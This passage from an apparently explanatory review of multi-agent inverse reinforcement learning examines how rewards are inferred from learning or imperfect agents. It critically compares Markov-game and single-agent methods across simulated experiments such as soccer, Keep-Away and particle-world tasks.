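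The mice's apparent preference for company may partly reflect the reward for arriving together. The inferred reward was a sum of separate terms for each mouse's position and the distance between the mice, and such a sum can't fully represent a payoff that requires both mice to be in the right zone.

### Agents who are still learning

If agents are still learning, an observer can replace the equilibrium assumption with a model of how they learn. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) does this for a single agent. It assumes that the agent updates its policy with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and that the observer knows the learning rate, which must be small. An and Du model how several agents learn, using the score-updating rule described earlier.

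Changing behaviour can reveal more about payoffs than equilibrium play. Suppose each driver at the crossing considers only the other's last action and chooses by a softmax with λ = 3. The row driver then swerves in 95% of encounters after the column driver went straight, and in 42% after the column driver swerved. From these rates we can infer that swerving is better by 9 if the column driver goes straight and worse by 1 if the column driver swerves. One quantal response equilibrium would reveal only a weighted average of these two payoff differences.

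An and Du prove a general version of this. If an agent responds to the others' actions by a softmax with known λ, then for each joint action of the others that the observer sees it respond to, its choice probabilities determine the payoff differences between its own actions. They also prove that the estimates converge to the true values, but that proof assumes independent samples, and samples recorded from a learning process are not independent.

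An and Du tested their method on simulated learners. In one experiment, four agents had five actions each, and a random neural network set their payoffs. The method recovered the payoff differences more accurately than a full table of payoffs fitted with the same learning model. In games with congestion charges or contributions to a public good, a model given the correct payoff formula did best, and An and Du's method came close without it. Their method also recovered payoff differences well with up to 300 agents, though its predictions of the agents' joint behaviour became less accurate as the number of agents grew.

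The method depends heavily on the assumed learning rule. When An and Du gave it the wrong learning parameters, it predicted behaviour poorly in new conditions. For example, an observer who assumes half the true λ can infer payoffs half their true size, which give wrong predictions once λ changes. The learning rule also leaves out how an agent's action affects the others' future behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the method would therefore treat defecting as better by 2 in every round and, like the model without memory, infer a taste for cooperating.

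### Noise and systematic mistakes

Bergerson's review distinguishes noise, which varies at random, from biases, which push an agent's choices consistently in one direction. A softmax model accounts for noise, but an observer who uses one can mistake a bias for a preference. For instance, a row driver who counts losses double acts as if the payoffs were −2 for yielding to a driver who goes straight and −20 for a crash. An observer who assumes a payoff of −1 for yielding would explain the same choices with a crash payoff of −19, nearly twice the true loss of 10. Bergerson warns that modelling specific biases can also distort the inference if those biases change over time.

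For zero-sum games, *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2018) assumes only that the demonstrators perform "decently well". According to Bergerson, the method computes a Nash equilibrium under the current reward estimate, then adjusts the reward to narrow the gap between the demonstrators' performance and that of the equilibrium. In a pursuit game between two teams of two, it handled demonstrations of varying quality better than two earlier methods. The method suits zero-sum games because all equilibria of such a game have the same value, unlike the three equilibria in the crossing example.

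Villin and Dimitrakakis don't assume a specific model of behaviour. The better of their two methods first infers a probability distribution over the agents' policies from the recordings, and then a distribution over rewards for those policies. It needs only a prior on how close to optimal the policies are, and they report that it performed significantly better than methods that assume a particular kind of behaviour. This prior is necessary because if agents could be arbitrarily far from optimal, every reward function would fit every recording.

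## How do the two approaches compare in experiments?

Few experiments compare a Markov-game method with a single-agent one on the same recordings. In those that do, the Markov-game method imitated cooperating agents better, but the results for competing agents are less clear. The single-agent method's largest failures occurred in tests where it also had less information than the Markov-game method. Nearly all the tests use small simulated games, because most measures of success require the true reward.

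### Four interactive settings

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* provides a broad recent comparison. In each of its four simulated settings, a learner knows its own reward and infers the reward of the other player, the expert. The baselines include a Markov-game method, a single-agent maximum-likelihood method, and a cooperative method that assumes the two players share one reward. The researchers used the inferred rewards to compute policies for both players, then measured the policies' returns under the true rewards. The table gives the learner's average return.

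| Setting | Policies from the true rewards | Markov-game IRL | Shared-reward IRL | Single-agent IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception game | 5.03 | 5.12 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft team | 19.01 | 18.89 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Robot and human | −20.22 | −20.63 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Computer security | −16.96 | −17.08 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

The Markov-game method comes close to the true-reward benchmark in all four settings. The shared-reward method does so only in the StarCraft task, where two units fight a stronger enemy and share a reward. Single-agent IRL misses the benchmark in all four settings, by far the most when a robot has to move around a human.

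But the two methods learned from different demonstrations. In those given to the Markov-game method, both players followed their true rewards. In those given to the single-agent method, the expert followed its true reward but was responding to a partner that followed the learner's initial, untrained reward estimate. The paper attributes the single-agent method's failure to ignoring how the players influence each other, but this experiment can't separate that cause from the difference in data. A fairer test would use the same demonstrations for both methods.

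The deception game also shows why a high return can be a bad sign. Two cooperating agents, who together count as the learner, try to reach a target landmark and keep away an adversary that doesn't know which of two landmarks is the target. With single-agent IRL, the cooperating agents earned 13.09, more than twice their benchmark, while the adversary earned −22.19, below its benchmark of −18.91. The inferred reward probably produced a weak adversary, which made the game easier for the cooperating agents. In games with conflicting interests, the distance from the benchmark is therefore more informative than the return itself.

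### Simulated soccer

*Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* was an early attempt to find out whether Markov-game methods are needed. Two players, A and B, move on a 4 × 5 grid and try to carry a ball into the opponent's goal. If they land on the same square, the ball changes hands with probability 0.6. The positions of the players and the ball give 800 states. The game is zero-sum, and the observer knows both players' minimax policies and the transition probabilities.

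The single-agent method accounted for the opponent by averaging A's rewards and transitions over B's known policy, which gives A's induced MDP. Each method searched for the reward closest to a Gaussian prior among those that satisfied its inequalities, and neither had to compute an equilibrium during inference. In the first version of the game, where rewards depended only on the state, the joint method's estimates were visibly closer to the true rewards.

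The joint method's advantage in this version comes from adding B's inequalities, which constrain A's reward because B's reward is its negative. Both methods impose equivalent inequalities for A, since averaging over B's actions doesn't change a reward that depends only on the state. An observer who knows that the game is zero-sum could add B's inequalities to the single-agent problem too. The test therefore measures what B's behaviour reveals about A's reward, as in the matching pennies example.

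In a second version, a player with the ball could also shoot from a distance, with a chance of success that depended on its position. The researchers tried three prior means. The weak one rewarded only having the ball, the medium one was based on a guess that the goal area covered four squares on each side, and the strong one used the two correct goal squares. In 5,000 simulated games, A then planned with the single-agent rewards and B with the joint ones. Each player computed a minimax policy, treating its own rewards as the true ones. The table gives B's share of the games that had a winner.

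| Prior mean | Ball never changes hands | Changes hands with probability 0.6 | Always changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 77% | 63% | 62% |
| Strong | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Players with equally good rewards should be evenly matched, so the joint rewards were clearly better for this purpose. The paper gives three possible explanations: single-agent IRL treats the opponent as passive, it has difficulty with the randomised strategies that games often require, and it captures only the part of the equilibrium that appears in the transitions.

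Better prior knowledge should have helped the single-agent method, but it lost every decided game with the strong prior and did best with the medium prior. A lack of information about the goals can't explain this pattern.

Part of the problem may be how A used the averaged reward. When B has the ball, A's true reward depends on whether B shoots. The averaged reward replaces that decision with B's usual shooting rate, so in A's model of the game B gains nothing by choosing to shoot. This reward works for finding A's best response to B's recorded policy, but a minimax policy has to consider everything B might do, which requires payoffs for joint actions. The experiment shows that averaged rewards are a poor basis for planning against an opponent that may play any policy, but not that they fail to explain A's recorded play.

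### Training together or one agent at a time

"Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" reports a cleaner comparison. It tests MA-GAIL, a multi-agent imitation method with one discriminator per agent, against a baseline that applies the single-agent version of the method to each agent in turn. For each agent, the baseline cloned the other agents' policies from the demonstrations and trained the agent among these clones. It then put the separately trained agents together. This is the per-agent reduction with an adversarial imitation method in place of IRL. Both versions had the same demonstrations and started from cloned policies.

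In the cooperative navigation task, three agents have to cover three landmarks. The table gives their average return for different numbers of recorded episodes. The demonstrators earned −13.5 and random policies −128.1.

| Method | 100 episodes | 200 episodes | 300 episodes | 400 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | −56.8 | −43.1 | −35.7 | −25.8 |
| Each agent trained separately | −55.0 | −39.2 | −29.9 | −18.8 |
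| Trained together, separate rewards | −50.0 | −25.6 | −24.1 | −15.6 |
| Trained together, one shared reward | −46.7 | −23.1 | −21.5 | −15.3 |

With 200 episodes, joint training with separate rewards earned 12.1 less than the demonstrators, and separate training earned 25.7 less. With 400 episodes, the shortfalls shrank to 2.1 and 5.3, so separate training still did worse. Joint training with separate rewards also did better in a second task, in which a speaker had to direct a listener to the right landmark. With 400 episodes, it earned −7.3 and separate training earned −9.4, compared with −6.2 for the demonstrators.

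A plausible reason is that separately trained agents learn with imperfect clones of their partners and are paired with the real ones only at the end. More recordings make the clones more accurate, which would explain why the gap narrows. This fits Fu and colleagues' bound, in which errors in the estimated policies add to the reduction's error.

Training with one shared reward, shown in the last row of the table, gave the best results at every sample size. This amounts to single-agent imitation of the team's joint policy. The agents did share a reward here, and assuming so left less to learn. A single-agent reduction can therefore do worse than a joint method with separate rewards if it models each agent separately, or better if it treats the whole team as one agent.

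The competitive tests were less decisive. The researchers trained each side on 100 recorded episodes and let it play against a cloned opponent. In a game where an adversary tries to keep an agent from reaching a landmark, the agent scored 28.7 after joint training with separate rewards and 26.2 after separate training. For prey escaping from three predators, the scores were −85.0 and −90.6, respectively. But scores varied widely across the 100 test episodes. The standard errors of the two differences were about 2.6 and 7.6, so neither difference is clear evidence that joint training works better. These tests also measured only imitation, not how well a method infers rewards.

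### Keep-Away

Fu and colleagues compared their per-agent IRL method with MA-GAIL on Keep-Away, a similar pursuit game in which an agent tries to reach a landmark at the centre of a continuous plane while an adversary tries to push it away. Both players start at random positions, and each run lasts 25 steps. Both methods used the same procedure to improve policies. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten random seeds. The maximum regret is an estimate of the Nash gap under the true rewards.

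| Policies | Maximum regret | Agent's return | Adversary's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 0.011 ± 0.013 | −3.84 ± 0.05 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.032 ± 0.038 | −3.87 ± 0.14 | −0.03 ± 0.14 |
| MA-GAIL | 0.033 ± 0.026 | −3.94 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.13 |
| Per-agent IRL | 0.067 ± 0.063 | −6.50 ± 1.90 | −0.12 ± 1.66 |
| Random | 41.3 ± 9.1 | −37.5 ± 13.0 | −4.1 ± 15.9 |

Fu and colleagues call the three learning methods roughly equivalent. That is fair for regret, since all three are extremely close to equilibrium compared with random play, but the methods differ in the agent's return. Under per-agent IRL, the agent's return was 2.66 lower than the demonstrators', about 8% of the difference between expert and random play, whereas under MA-GAIL it was only 0.10 lower. With ten seeds, the 2.66 shortfall is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

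An agent can have both low regret and a low return, because regret compares its return with the best it could get against the learned adversary. A more obstructive adversary would lower both the agent's return and that best possible return. However, the adversary's return makes this explanation less likely. The adversary's reward is the agent's distance from the landmark plus a term that encourages the adversary to stay near the landmark. When we add the two players' returns, the agent's distance cancels and only the second term remains. This sum fell from about −3.8 to −6.6, which suggests that the learned adversary also stayed farther from the landmark than the expert one and wasn't better at guarding it.

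Alternatively, the regret estimate may be too low. To estimate regret, the researchers continued to optimise each learned policy and recorded how much its return improved. They acknowledge that the estimate depends on the optimiser. If a policy is stuck where small changes don't help, the estimate will be close to zero even if a very different policy would do much better. Testing each learned policy against the corresponding expert opponent would help distinguish the explanations.

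Keep-Away is also a weak test of reward inference, because simple cloning did as well as MA-GAIL and better than per-agent IRL. Fu and colleagues chose not to measure how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, because shaping and rescaling make such comparisons difficult. Their auction test is the main evidence on how well the inferred rewards work when the opponents change.

### Comparing the rewards themselves

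Yu and colleagues measured closeness to the true reward in three particle-world tasks, with 200 recorded episodes each. They compared their adversarial method, MA-AIRL, with MA-GAIL. Both methods train all agents together, so the experiment doesn't test whether joint training is better than a per-agent reduction. The distinction between the two approaches is also less clear than it sounds. *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (Jeon, Barde and colleagues, 2020) describes MA-AIRL as single-agent adversarial IRL applied to multi-agent problems.

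In the competitive task, the average linear correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL. For MA-AIRL's adversary, the linear correlation was 0.67, but the rank correlation was 0.91, so the inferred reward ordered outcomes well but captured the relative sizes of their rewards less accurately. In cooperative navigation, MA-GAIL's correlation started high and then fell sharply during training, as expected if its discriminators become uninformative.

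A high correlation between the inferred and true rewards is limited evidence that the inferred reward is accurate, because it covers only the states and actions that the researchers sampled and can miss payoffs that matter only after an unusual deviation. The correlation can also be low when the two rewards differ only by shaping, even though they support the same equilibria.

### Methods that average over the other agents

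The paper that introduced MA-UITD compares MA-AIRL with MA-UITD and with MAMQL, the method from *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*. MA-UITD and MAMQL both use the value of each agent's own action, averaged over the other agents' actions. The per-agent reduction uses the same averaging step, but these two methods are not plain single-agent baselines, because they start from a Markov game and infer rewards for all agents. The table gives the true returns of the learned policies, averaged over three training runs.

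| Game and role | Demonstrators | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: two agents cover two landmarks | −21.6 | −22.1 | −28.1 | −21.8 |
| Push: adversary | 0.72 | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Push: agent seeking the landmark | −7.23 | −7.89 | −7.44 | −7.32 |
| Gems: average of both agents | 3.58 | 0.52 | 2.59 | 2.95 |

In the cooperative game Spread, the two averaging methods came first and last, so averaging doesn't by itself make a method better or worse. Both beat MA-AIRL in Push and Gems, where the agents' interests at least partly conflict. Their lead in Gems was large because MA-AIRL learned only the competitive half of the demonstrated behaviour.

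The methods also differ in other ways that could explain these results. MA-AIRL relies on adversarial training, which can be unstable. MAMQL avoids this but still runs policies in a simulator during training, while MA-UITD uses only the recordings. An experiment that changed only the averaging step would be more informative about the question here.

MA-UITD's inferred rewards had the highest correlations with the true ones in all three games. In Spread, they correctly made one landmark more attractive to an agent when its partner was near the other. The method could represent this even though it averages over the partner's actions, because its reward depends on both agents' positions. MA-AIRL's rewards instead had narrow peaks around single landmarks, and MAMQL inferred markedly different rewards for two agents that shared the same true reward. MA-UITD may have had some advantage in this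 game because its reward network received the distances between agents and landmarks as inputs.

### Why simulated games dominate

In a simulated game, researchers choose the reward, so they can check whether a method recovers it. They also need the true reward to calculate returns and the Nash gap. Without it, the only one of the usual measures they can calculate is the similarity between predicted and recorded behaviour. Simulation also lets them test what would happen if an agent deviated, or if a learned policy played against an expert opponent.

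This control makes the results harder to generalize. The demonstrators are usually trained policies that pursue a fixed reward in the same environment where the observer makes inferences. Yu and colleagues, for instance, trained their experts with the same reinforcement learning algorithm that they used inside MA-AIRL. People and animals may break the assumptions of both approaches in ways that such experts don't. Most of the games also have only two or three agents, so they provide little evidence about larger groups, where the per-agent reduction should save the most computation.

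The mouse experiment in *MA-UITD* shows why the two approaches are harder to compare on real data. Nobody knows the animals' true reward functions, so the inferred rewards can't be correlated with them. The researchers also had to restrict the form of the reward in advance, because too many explanations would otherwise fit the data. They warn that estimates for rarely visited positions depend largely on the method's built-in assumptions. A single-agent model and a Markov-game model could predict the recorded movements equally well but give different explanations for why a follower stays close to its leader.

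With recorded traffic, a researcher can train one simulated car while the surrounding cars replay their recorded paths, or train all the cars together. In the first case, if the learned car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the replayed car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Training all the cars together lets them react to one another, but the recordings can't show whether real drivers would have reacted the same way.
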